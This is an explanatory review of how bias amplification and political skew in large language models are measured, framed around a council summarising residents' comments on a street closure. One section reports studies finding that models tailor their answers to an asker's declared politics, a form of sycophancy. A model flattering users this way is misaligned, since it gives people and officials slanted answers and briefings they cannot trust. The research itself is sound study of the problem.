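# Bias amplification toward particular groups in large language models, and its effect on contested public-policy deliberation

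## What does it mean for a language model to amplify a bias?

Bias amplification occurs when a statistical model's output shows a larger difference between groups than its source material does. The idea comes from image recognition. It matters for politics because public bodies have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize what citizens tell them. For example, a town council that proposes to close its main shopping street to cars might use a language model to condense four thousand residents' comments into two pages. Suppose most commenters in the centre support the plan and most in the outlying districts oppose it, but many in each area disagree with the majority. If the summary describes the centre as in favour and the outskirts as opposed, councillors will think residents are more sharply divided by area than the comments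 show.

The council is running a public consultation, in which an authority asks people for their views on a proposal but makes the decision itself. In deliberation, participants also listen to one another's reasons, answer them and sometimes change their minds. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, traces the ideal of deliberation to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that everyone should have an equal opportunity to speak and be heard. Institutions fall short of this ideal even without AI. Sharoff warns that officials may disregard a reply that breaks the conventions of official argument, and many people cannot easily read the invitation to reply. In one test he describes, at least 92% of the sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying.

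Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text (about 500 billion words for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model). They then usually fine-tune it on example dialogues and apply preference training, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model toward answers that human raters prefer. Preference training can also concentrate a model's answers on one dominant opinion.

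### A measure from image recognition

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the person carrying it out. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones. The researchers measured amplification by subtracting each gender's share of an activity in the training photographs from its share in the model's labels, then averaging the differences over the cases in which that gender made up more than half of the training examples. The average was five percentage points, compared with 17 for cooking, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

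One reason a model can exaggerate a pattern in its data, even when it has learned the pattern correctly, is that it has to choose a single answer. Suppose a system has learned, correctly, that 60% of residents in the centre support the street closure. If it must predict each resident's view separately and has no other information about them, its best prediction is "supports" every time, so the predictions show 100% support.

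Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed how much measured amplification can depend on this kind of detail. They took the 2017 model's output on a second set of photographs and adjusted the cut-off for labelling a person a man, so that it predicted men about as often as they appeared. Measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

They also found faults in the measure itself. It did not account for how common each group was overall. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure classed ovens as a male object. But the photographs contained about two and a half times as many men as women, so men were under-represented in the oven pictures relative to their numbers. When the model linked ovens with women even more strongly, the measure recorded a fall in bias. The measure also tracked only associations in which a group was over-represented,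 so with three or more groups it could miss cases where the model made a group's under-representation worse.

The old measure's most important fault, where opinions are concerned, is that it merged two errors. A model can wrongly infer the object from the person, or the person from the object. In pictures with keyboards, the share of men rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions because the model was inferring "man" from the keyboard. It was not inferring keyboards from men, since it predicted keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men. A summariser of public comments could make either error. It could assume an opinion from a postcode, or assume that an unsigned objection came from the outskirts.

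Wang and Russakovsky therefore score the two directions separately. From group to opinion, in slightly simplified notation, the score is:

**amplification = the average of s × Δ over every group g and every opinion t**

Here Δ is the share of group g to which the model assigns opinion t, minus the share of g that holds t in the baseline. The baseline is whatever the model's output is compared with. The sign s is +1 if g and t occur together in the baseline more often than chance would predict, and −1 otherwise.

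Let group A be the residents of the centre, 60% of whom support the closure, and group B the residents of the outskirts, 40% of whom do. A model reports 85% and 15%. For A, Δ is +0.25 and s is +1. For B, Δ is −0.25 and s is −1, because B goes with support less often than chance would predict. Both products are +0.25, and so is their average. The same sum gives very different verdicts on other reports:

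| Model reports support in A and B | Gap | Score | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 15% | 70 points | +0.25 | The 20-point gap has grown: bias amplification |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0 | The model reproduces the gap |
| 50% and 50% | none | −0.10 | The model erases the gap |
| 75% and 55% | 20 points | 0 | Support is 15 points too high in both groups |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points, reversed | −0.20 | The right amount of difference, assigned to the wrong groups |

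Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), who adopt the measure in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, point out that a score of zero means only that the model's output is as biased as the data, and that a negative score means the model has dampened the bias. The model in the fourth row would tell the council that both areas back the closure, when the outskirts oppose it. This is skew, meaning any systematic difference between the views that a model expresses or reports and those of the people concerned. It is not amplification, because the gap between the groups has stayed the same.

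Hall and colleagues also found, using artificially marked images, that amplification arose mainly where the model could recognise the group more easily than the category it had to predict. In a written comment, a postcode at the top is easier to recognise than a hedged opinion in the body. The experiment involved no text, so it is only weak evidence about where a summariser might go wrong.

Averaging scores across questions can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the council also asks about a bus lane, which 85% of A and 15% of B support, and the model reports 60% and 40%. That question scores −0.25 and the street closure scores +0.25, so the average is zero even though the model got both questions badly wrong. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, produced such a case with altered images of digits, where changes of +0.61 and −0.60 gave an overall score of about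 zero. They prefer to average the sizes of the changes and ignore the signs. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) object in *DPA* that this makes a model that shrinks a gap look the same as one that widens it.

Tokas and colleagues point out that the directional formula also fails on balanced data. If A and B both stood at 50% and the model reported 85% and 15%, the formula would return zero, because the baseline has no association between group and opinion to amplify. They propose training a second program to guess opinion from group, once on the real data and once on the model's output, and comparing how well it does each time. For a consultation with only a few questions, printing each group's real and reported figures side by side would be simpler.

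### Larger than what?

Whether a language model amplifies a bias depends on the baseline its output is compared with. Researchers use three baselines: the model's training data, a surveyed population, and the comments the model was given to summarise.

The same output can amplify a bias relative to one baseline and dampen it relative to another. Suppose a representative survey of a town finds that 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a scheme. In the model's training data, support for such schemes is 80% among people like those in A and 20% among people like those in B. In the comments sent to the council, it is 90% and 10%, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write in. The model's summary implies 85% and 15%. It therefore amplifies the division a lot relative to the survey (+0.25) and slightly relative to the training data (+0.05), but dampens it slightly relative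 to the comments (−0.05).

Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, linked occupations to "he" or "she", then compared the same outputs with three baselines. The score for guessing the pronoun from the occupation was +0.137 against an even split between the pronouns, +0.037 against English Wikipedia, which was part of the underlying model's training data, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. They call the choice of baseline "value-laden", which seems right because no calculation can settle whether a model ought to match the workforce, Wikipedia or an equal split.

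The right baseline depends on what the council wants to know. It can compare the summary with the comments to check whether the summary is faithful, or with a survey to check whether it reflects what the town thinks. If the comments are unrepresentative, even a perfectly faithful summary of them won't match the survey. The training data are useful for finding out where a distortion came from.

### The missing baseline

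Bias amplification, in its original sense, is measured against the training data, which outsiders cannot see for most language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall probably reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new. Training data were among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least.

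The law may slowly change this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement could begin only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The official template covers where the data came from and how the developer processed them, so even full compliance would not show what share of the texts favours closing streets to cars.

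Bias amplification can be hard to measure even when the training data are public. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on public data. They compared the gender balance of its images with that of its training images for 62 occupations. At first, the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. But the test prompts didn't mention gender (for example, "a photo of the face of an engineer"), while more than half of the training captions did. Caption writers tended to state the gender when it was unexpected, doing so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. When the researchers kept only captions that lacked gender words and resembled the prompts, the measured amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves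 as prompts, it was 0.68 points.

So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike things. Anyone who studies opinions can make the same mistake. A survey question looks very little like the sentences in which people argue about traffic online, so a model's survey answers may differ from the balance of opinion in those sentences for reasons unrelated to amplification.

A few developers of language models publish their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training texts of three such models and used other language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88. Even with only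 eight issues, this is good evidence that the models' skew resembles that of their data. It cannot show amplification, because a correlation doesn't measure scale. A model that doubled every leaning in its data would still correlate with them perfectly. Ceron and colleagues also say that their results show an association, not causation.

Open models also let researchers compare a model with its own earlier versions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the measured proportion of bias in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, one of the models Ceron and colleagues examined, was 17.8% after pretraining, about 36% after fine-tuning on examples and just over half after the later stages. Measured bias therefore grew during training, though the pretrained model needed a special question format and the figures don't compare the model's bias with that of its training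 data.

Sharoff writes that language models "tend to amplify the patterns more frequent in their data". For commercial systems, this is a reasonable hypothesis that outsiders can seldom test directly. Much of what the literature calls amplification is a difference between models' answers and survey results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), for example, reported that training on human feedback seemed to amplify models' misalignment with the American public, as measured by opinion polls. The finding is still important, but it leaves open whether the models were more skewed than their training data or merely copied its skew.

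### Comparing whole distributions

Percentages of support are enough to compare answers to yes-or-no questions. Most surveys offer a scale, which calls for comparing opinion distributions, meaning the share of a group's or a model's answers that falls on each option. Santurkar and colleagues took the human distributions from Pew Research Center polls, using 1,498 questions with results for 60 demographic groups in the United States. For the models, they presented each question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter as its next word. They set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Using the probabilities avoids the forced choice that turned 60% into 100% above.

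They then needed a way to measure the distance between two distributions, but the obvious measures ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". A measure that only checks whether the answers match would score both models as equally wrong, even though the first model's answer is closer to the group's.

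The earth mover's distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, avoids this. Each distribution is like a row of evenly spaced piles of earth, one for each option. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. Dividing by the largest possible value, the number of options minus one, puts the result between 0 and 1. On a four-point scale, the model that answers "a fair amount" is now 0.33 away from the group, and the model that answers "not at all" is 1 away.

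Suppose residents' answers on four ordered options, from strong support to strong opposition, are distributed (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and a model's are distributed (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). To turn the first distribution into the second with the least movement, we can shift 0.3 from the first option to the last, which is three steps, and 0.1 from the second to the third, which is one step. The total movement is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives a normalised earth mover's distance of 0.33. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this distance from 1 and average over all the questions to get a score they call alignment, which would be 0.67 for this single question.

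Earth mover's distance can be the same for very different errors. Suppose half a town is strongly for a policy and half is strongly against it, and a model places everyone in the two mild options between. The distance is again 0.33, but here the model has made a polarized town look moderate, a form of flattening, whereas in the earlier example it turned a supportive town into an opposed one. The distance also doesn't show the direction of a skew, which a claim of amplification requires. If 60% of a town says yes, a model that puts the figure at 85% and one that puts it at 35% are equally far off, but the first inflates the majority and the second overturns it.

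### Groups and minority views

All these measures begin by sorting people into groups, which hides a choice about who might lose out. A sub-population is a group defined by a characteristic its members share, such as age, education, party, language or, in the council's case, address. A minority view is an opinion that few of the people consulted hold, whatever group they belong to.

Sometimes a summary leaves out both a group and an opinion. Suppose 5% of those who reply to the council are disabled drivers who park on the shopping street. Nearly all of them object that they could no longer reach the pharmacy, and hardly anyone else mentions it. If the summary drops this objection, comparing it with disabled residents' replies would reveal the omission.

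Suppose another 5% want the council to try the closure for six months before making it permanent. They are spread evenly across ages, districts and parties, so when the summary leaves them out, every sub-population loses the same small share of its replies. If they also support and oppose the closure in the same proportions as their neighbours, the gap in support between the centre and the outskirts does not change, and the directional score for support of the closure is zero. A breakdown of that support by age, district or party would not reveal the omission, even though the summary has lost the proposal most likely to settle the dispute.

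## Whose opinions does a model express when no group is named?

People who ask a chatbot whether a town should close its shopping street to cars seldom say whose view they want, but the answer can still lean towards the views of one part of the public. Researchers look for this default skew by asking a model survey questions without naming a group, then finding which real group's answers are closest to the model's.

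### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, the founding study of this kind, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Its questions cover subjects such as guns, race, privacy and driverless cars. The researchers defined 60 groups by traits that Pew records about its respondents, including age, education, religion, income and marital status.

The alignment score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how closely each model's opinions match those of each group and of the country as a whole. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

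Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the country as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The models that had only been pretrained expressed opinions closest to those of people on lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closest to liberals, high earners, the well educated and people with no religion. AI21's feedback-trained model kept the earlier pattern, so this kind of training doesn't always move a model towards the same people. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, the widowed, Mormons and those who often attend religious services.

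Even among the liberal models, two that OpenAI had trained with feedback were closer to conservatives on religion. One of them was text-davinci-003, and its answers also barely reflected disagreement among people. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and by this measure its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%.

All nine models are now obsolete. What survives is the method, and a list of groups worth checking in newer models.

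### Why Mongolia came second

OpinionQA covers only the United States. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues built a counterpart for other countries, GlobalOpinionQA, from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar and Egypt. Asking questions in a country's own language brought the models' answers closer to its people's in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

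Rankings of countries have also exposed a weakness in the alignment score. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, ranked 66 countries and regions by how well an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, matched their answers to the World Values Survey. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the answer options. The model's stated percentages were also fairly even, so the match required no information about Mongolia.

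A model can score high by spreading its answers evenly. If a town's answers, from strong support to strong opposition, are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), a model with no information about the town that puts 25% on each option scores 0.83. A model that puts everything on strong support, the town's most common answer, scores 0.67, the same as a model that reverses the town's distribution to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The 25% model would also score 0.83 for a town that opposed the policy just as strongly.

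OpinionQA found that models trained on human feedback matched the public's opinions less closely. Some of that drop may reflect less varied answers rather than a move towards a different group, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will usually score worse even when it picks the option that most people chose. Santurkar and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing text-davinci-003 with each political group's most common answers. It came closest to those of liberals and moderates, so the liberal lean doesn't depend on the score's penalty for concentrated answers.

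Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring a model's opinion distribution: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, which determine the model's answer, and asking the model to write a percentage for each option. When the prompt named a country, the written percentages matched that country's survey results better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 for three open models, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. But on average, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the model's most likely answer on 37% of the questions. When no country was named, the figure ranged from 32% to 44%, depending on the model.

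When Liu and colleagues compared only each method's top answer with the public's, the two methods came about equally close. The written percentages scored better because they were more spread out. Their good score can therefore describe a set of answers that users would not see. A council that asks what share of residents probably support a street closure, and then asks whether the closure is a good idea, may get one reply that leans toward the closure and one that leans against it.

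### Left of centre, by several measures

Much of the recent work is about where models fall between left and right in American politics. Several teams have answered this question without using the alignment score.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models, some of them released in 2026, on the scales that political scientists use for politicians and voters. They asked each model to vote as a member of Congress on 1,221 real bills and compared its votes with those of 1,327 members. Most models fell between the parties on the main partisan scale but were well to the liberal side on civil rights. When the models answered 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters, all of them fell on the Democratic side. Even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were to the left of the average woman in the survey.

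A model can look moderate on average because its strong positions cancel out. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

The first of those figures sounds more extreme than it is. A group's average includes its dissenters, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time. A model that always gave the answer most strong Democrats give would score to the left of the average strong Democrat, even though none of its answers would be unusual in that group. Forced choice turned 60% into 100% in the same way in the street closure example.

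Another measure is vocabulary. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) lists 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". Rozado asked models for thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and every chatbot's wording was closer to the Democrats'. The method works reasonably well on newspapers, where its results had a correlation of 0.80 with an independent rating of 48 outlets.

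A score of zero on this measure may not be politically neutral. Rozado also tested a model deliberately trained to be right-wing, and its vocabulary scored as only slightly Republican. He suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. The chatbots he tested are also old by now, with the most recent from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. Hall acknowledges,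 however, that readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one.

In a newer experiment with similar results, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people rate models' answers to Reddit questions on 20 divisive issues, without knowing which model wrote them. By default, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick received more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok 4.1 did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models received more approval from conservatives.

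These studies agree on the general direction but not on which developer's models lean most. Westwood's readers rated Google's models the least slanted, while Rozado ranked two Google models as the most biased. Westwood's readers gave xAI, the maker of Grok, the second-strongest left-leaning score, but Rozado ranked an early Grok among the least biased models, and Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's models the most conservative on average. The teams tested different versions with different questions, so no single ranking is a reliable guide for a buyer who wants the least partisan model.

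### Option order, wording and the person asking

A model's answer can depend on the order in which the options are listed. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop one pretrained model, Mistral Nemo, from part of their analysis because it always chose the first option, whether that was "support" or "oppose". Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of their 43 models, was also sensitive to order, so its place among the most liberal models in the comparisons with Congress and the Supreme Court probably deserves little weight.

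Most of the larger models passed the same check, and Santurkar and colleagues had found that shuffling the options did not change their conclusions. The wording of the questions matters somewhat more. Aldahoul and colleagues rephrased their voter questions and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged about 0.7 among the 33 models that regularly took a position. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the rewording, which seems too strong. If two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of the answers changed. That is unlikely to reverse a model's overall lean, but it could easily change its apparent position on a single issue.

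The asker's supposed identity has a much larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

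The researchers then took 500 of the most partisan questions and added a phrase in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to those of Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat an anonymous asker as someone who expects a liberal answer. For 30 of the questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the anonymous asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

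The explanation is plausible, but a model's account of what an asker wants is weak evidence of what produced its answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel point out. As further evidence, they note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. This adds little support, because there were only six models and one that starts further left has further to move to reach the same conservative answers.

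The left lean therefore appears when the asker is anonymous, but it does not reliably predict what a self-declared conservative will read. A councillor who mentions disliking the street closure before asking for a briefing on it might get a different briefing from a colleague who mentions supporting it. The experiment tested only questionnaires, so it is uncertain how far this result applies to longer documents.

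### Written answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between lettered options, and a model's forced choices may not predict what it writes when it can answer freely. Later researchers cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) for this objection about prediction, and Santurkar and colleagues listed it among the limits of their own study. The best reply is that Rozado, Westwood's team, and Stray and colleagues all examined free text and found a lean in the same direction.

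Models writing free text can avoid taking a side, and some often do. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. On 77 of them, most of the GPT model's texts were neutral or ambivalent. Grok's texts mostly supported the proposal on 50 issues. A multiple-choice test that made both models pick a side would hide this difference.

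None of the models wrote mostly opposing texts for any of the 107 proposals. The models may tend to agree with whatever the prompt puts forward, although the choice and wording of the proposals could also explain the result. A lean to the left or right does not explain it, because the proposals came from different parts of the political spectrum. When a council asks a model to write about the council's own plan, a bias towards the plan could matter more than a bias towards a party.

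Developers now publish their own tests of written answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that gives a model the same task from two opposing sides, such as defending Democratic and then Republican health policy, and checks whether it helps both equally well. Across 1,350 such pairs, the scores for even-handedness were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
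| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions from its app, which ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. The results were broadly similar when GPT-5 graded a sample instead, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

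OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, from neutral to angry, and has GPT-5 mark the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew more biased replies than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but few users ask politically slanted questions.

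These results are compatible with the studies that find a left lean, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the liberal option when it has to pick one. The paired test also covers only two sides. A model would get full marks if it argued well for and against the street closure but never mentioned the residents who want a six-month trial.

### A budget that is neither left nor right

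Some default skew doesn't fit clearly on a partisan scale. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. Pensions take 40% to 45% of actual social spending in Europe, but the models gave them an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. Housing got 8.7% in Spain, compared with about 2% in reality, and employment got about twice its real share.

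The models leaned left but were less generous with pensions than with housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models follow public debate, in which housing crises and youth unemployment are more prominent than pensions. Country of origin did not explain the pattern, since the two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

Part of the gap probably comes from the study's design. The prompt mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, although it also mentioned the ageing population. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, whereas the main items in the real budgets used for comparison add up to more than 90% without those three areas. An equal split among twelve areas would give each 8.3%, close to what the models gave housing and to the 7.9% that GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions. Some of what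 looks like a social policy may therefore be a tendency to spread money evenly, much as an even spread of answers produced the match with Mongolia.

The study's baseline is also what governments spend, which may not match what their citizens want, so the study can't show whose opinions the models share. But it shows that a model can differ greatly from existing policy in a direction that a test of partisan slant would miss.

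### Which groups current models resemble

The firmest conclusion is that most current models answer contested questions more like American Democrats than Republicans when the asker is anonymous. Tests based on surveys, hypothetical votes and readers' ratings all support this for models released since 2025. The size of the lean is much less certain, because it depends on the issue, whether the model can decline to take a side, and who appears to be asking.

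There is much less recent evidence about other groups. Törnberg and Schimmel sorted people by party, Westwood's team reported its ratings by party, and Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue. None of them checked whether the opinions new models express are still furthest from those of people over 65, widowed people and the devout. It is just as uncertain whether those opinions are still closest to those of high earners and graduates. Groups also overlap, so a model that leans Democratic will tend to look close to any group that leans Democratic, even if it doesn't reflect what is distinctive about that group's opinions.

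The contrast between a good fit with the United States and a poor one with Egypt or Myanmar is plausible, but Mongolia's second place shows that a high score alone proves little. Some researchers go further and argue that models' errors do not consistently favour any one group, a thesis known as "machine bias". The American results give a town council outside the United States a reason to test a model on local questions, but little indication of which residents the model will resemble.

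## How accurately does a model speak for a named group?

A council that wants to know what pensioners or shopkeepers think of a street closure can ask a language model to answer as one of them. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a named group is called steering. The instruction may be a single line ("Answer as a 70-year-old woman from the outskirts") or an invented interview in which the person has already given her age, schooling and marital status.

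Pollsters are interested in simulated respondents because real ones have become expensive and hard to reach. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, argue that cheap simulated polls could also help candidates and local governments that can't afford real ones. Others want to simulate individuals. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies "digital twins", which predict a particular citizen's views on policies that person has never rated. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, simulates how passengers would react to a long metro closure.

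Errors are hard to notice when a model answers as a member of a group. To check a simulated pensioner's answer, the council would have to pay for the survey of pensioners it hoped to avoid. A summary of residents' comments is easier to check, because anyone who doubts it can read the comments.

### Flattening, exaggeration and misplacement

Suppose a town has three groups of equal size, and a street closure is supported by 30% of group A, 50% of group B and 70% of group C. A model that reports 50% for all three is flattening, because it shows the groups as more alike than they are. A model that reports 10%, 50% and 90% is exaggerating the differences. A model that reports 50%, 70% and 30% has the right percentages but assigns them to the wrong groups, which is misplacement. Average support is 50% in every case, so a council that checked only the town-wide figure would find nothing wrong.

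da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, devised three scores to tell these failures apart. All of them use the earth mover's distance, which for a yes-or-no question is simply the difference in support.

**accuracy = 1 − the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group**

**adaptability = A or 1/A, whichever is smaller, where A is the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers, divided by the same median in the survey**

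**structure = ρ, or 0 if ρ is negative**

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is high when the pairs of groups furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

In the example, A and B are really 20 points apart, B and C are 20 apart, and A and C are 40 apart. The median distance is 20. The exaggerated report doubles every distance, so the measure A is 2 and adaptability is 0.5. The misplaced report keeps the median at 20 but puts B and C furthest apart.

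| Report for A, B and C | Failure | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | Flattening | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | Exaggeration | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 50%, 70%, 30% | Misplacement | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | Misplacement, with A and C swapped | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last row shows a weakness in the method. The report presents the closure's strongest supporters to the council as its strongest opponents, yet its overall score is higher than that of the exaggerated report, which puts the groups in the right order. This happens because swapping A and C leaves the distance between every pair of groups unchanged, so the adaptability and structure scores are perfect and only the accuracy score falls.

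### What the scores showed

da Silva and colleagues used four questions from the World Values Survey: how happy people are, where they stand between left and right, how often they attend religious services, and whether they think most people can be trusted. The respondents came from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. The researchers sorted them into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, then had models answer as members of each group. They tested six recent open models, an older one called Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. With different versions of the models and two ways of collecting answers, this produced 164 sets of results.

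Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 sets. The models' answers were often close to what people in general think, but showed little of which groups differ from each other.

Even the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. In the example above, reporting 50% for everyone scores 0.87 despite containing no information about the groups. da Silva and colleagues did the same with the real data, giving every group the survey's average answer. This method scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which had to guess the average. But a council that already had a decent town-wide poll would usually have gained nothing by asking these models to adjust it for each group.

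The models flattened differences between groups more often than they exaggerated them. Among 52 sets of results from the newer models as their developers released them, 43 showed too little difference and nine showed too much. All nine concerned religious attendance or trust, and ρ exceeded 0.1 in only one of them. So even when the models gave groups very different answers, the differences mostly did not match where the groups actually differ.

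These medians describe small open models better than the best commercial ones. The six open models have between 2 billion and 31 billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for only four of the 164 sets. Terra's overall score on religious attendance was 0.73, which requires a structure score of at least 0.38. On political position, however, it scored 0.27, below the 0.32 of a much older GPT-3 model. Within particular demographic categories, Terra had a higher structure score than that model in 109 of 120 comparisons. The two models differ in too many ways to say what caused the improvement.

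Retraining the models for a particular country did not help. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned each open model on survey questions paired with typical German answers, and separately with typical Mexican ones. The overall score fell by an average of 0.024 after the German training and 0.014 after the Mexican training. The Mexican versions' average answer for Mexicans moved 0.038 closer to the real Mexican average, but the overall score within Mexico still fell slightly. The models' answers for different groups had become more alike, with median adaptability dropping from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany.

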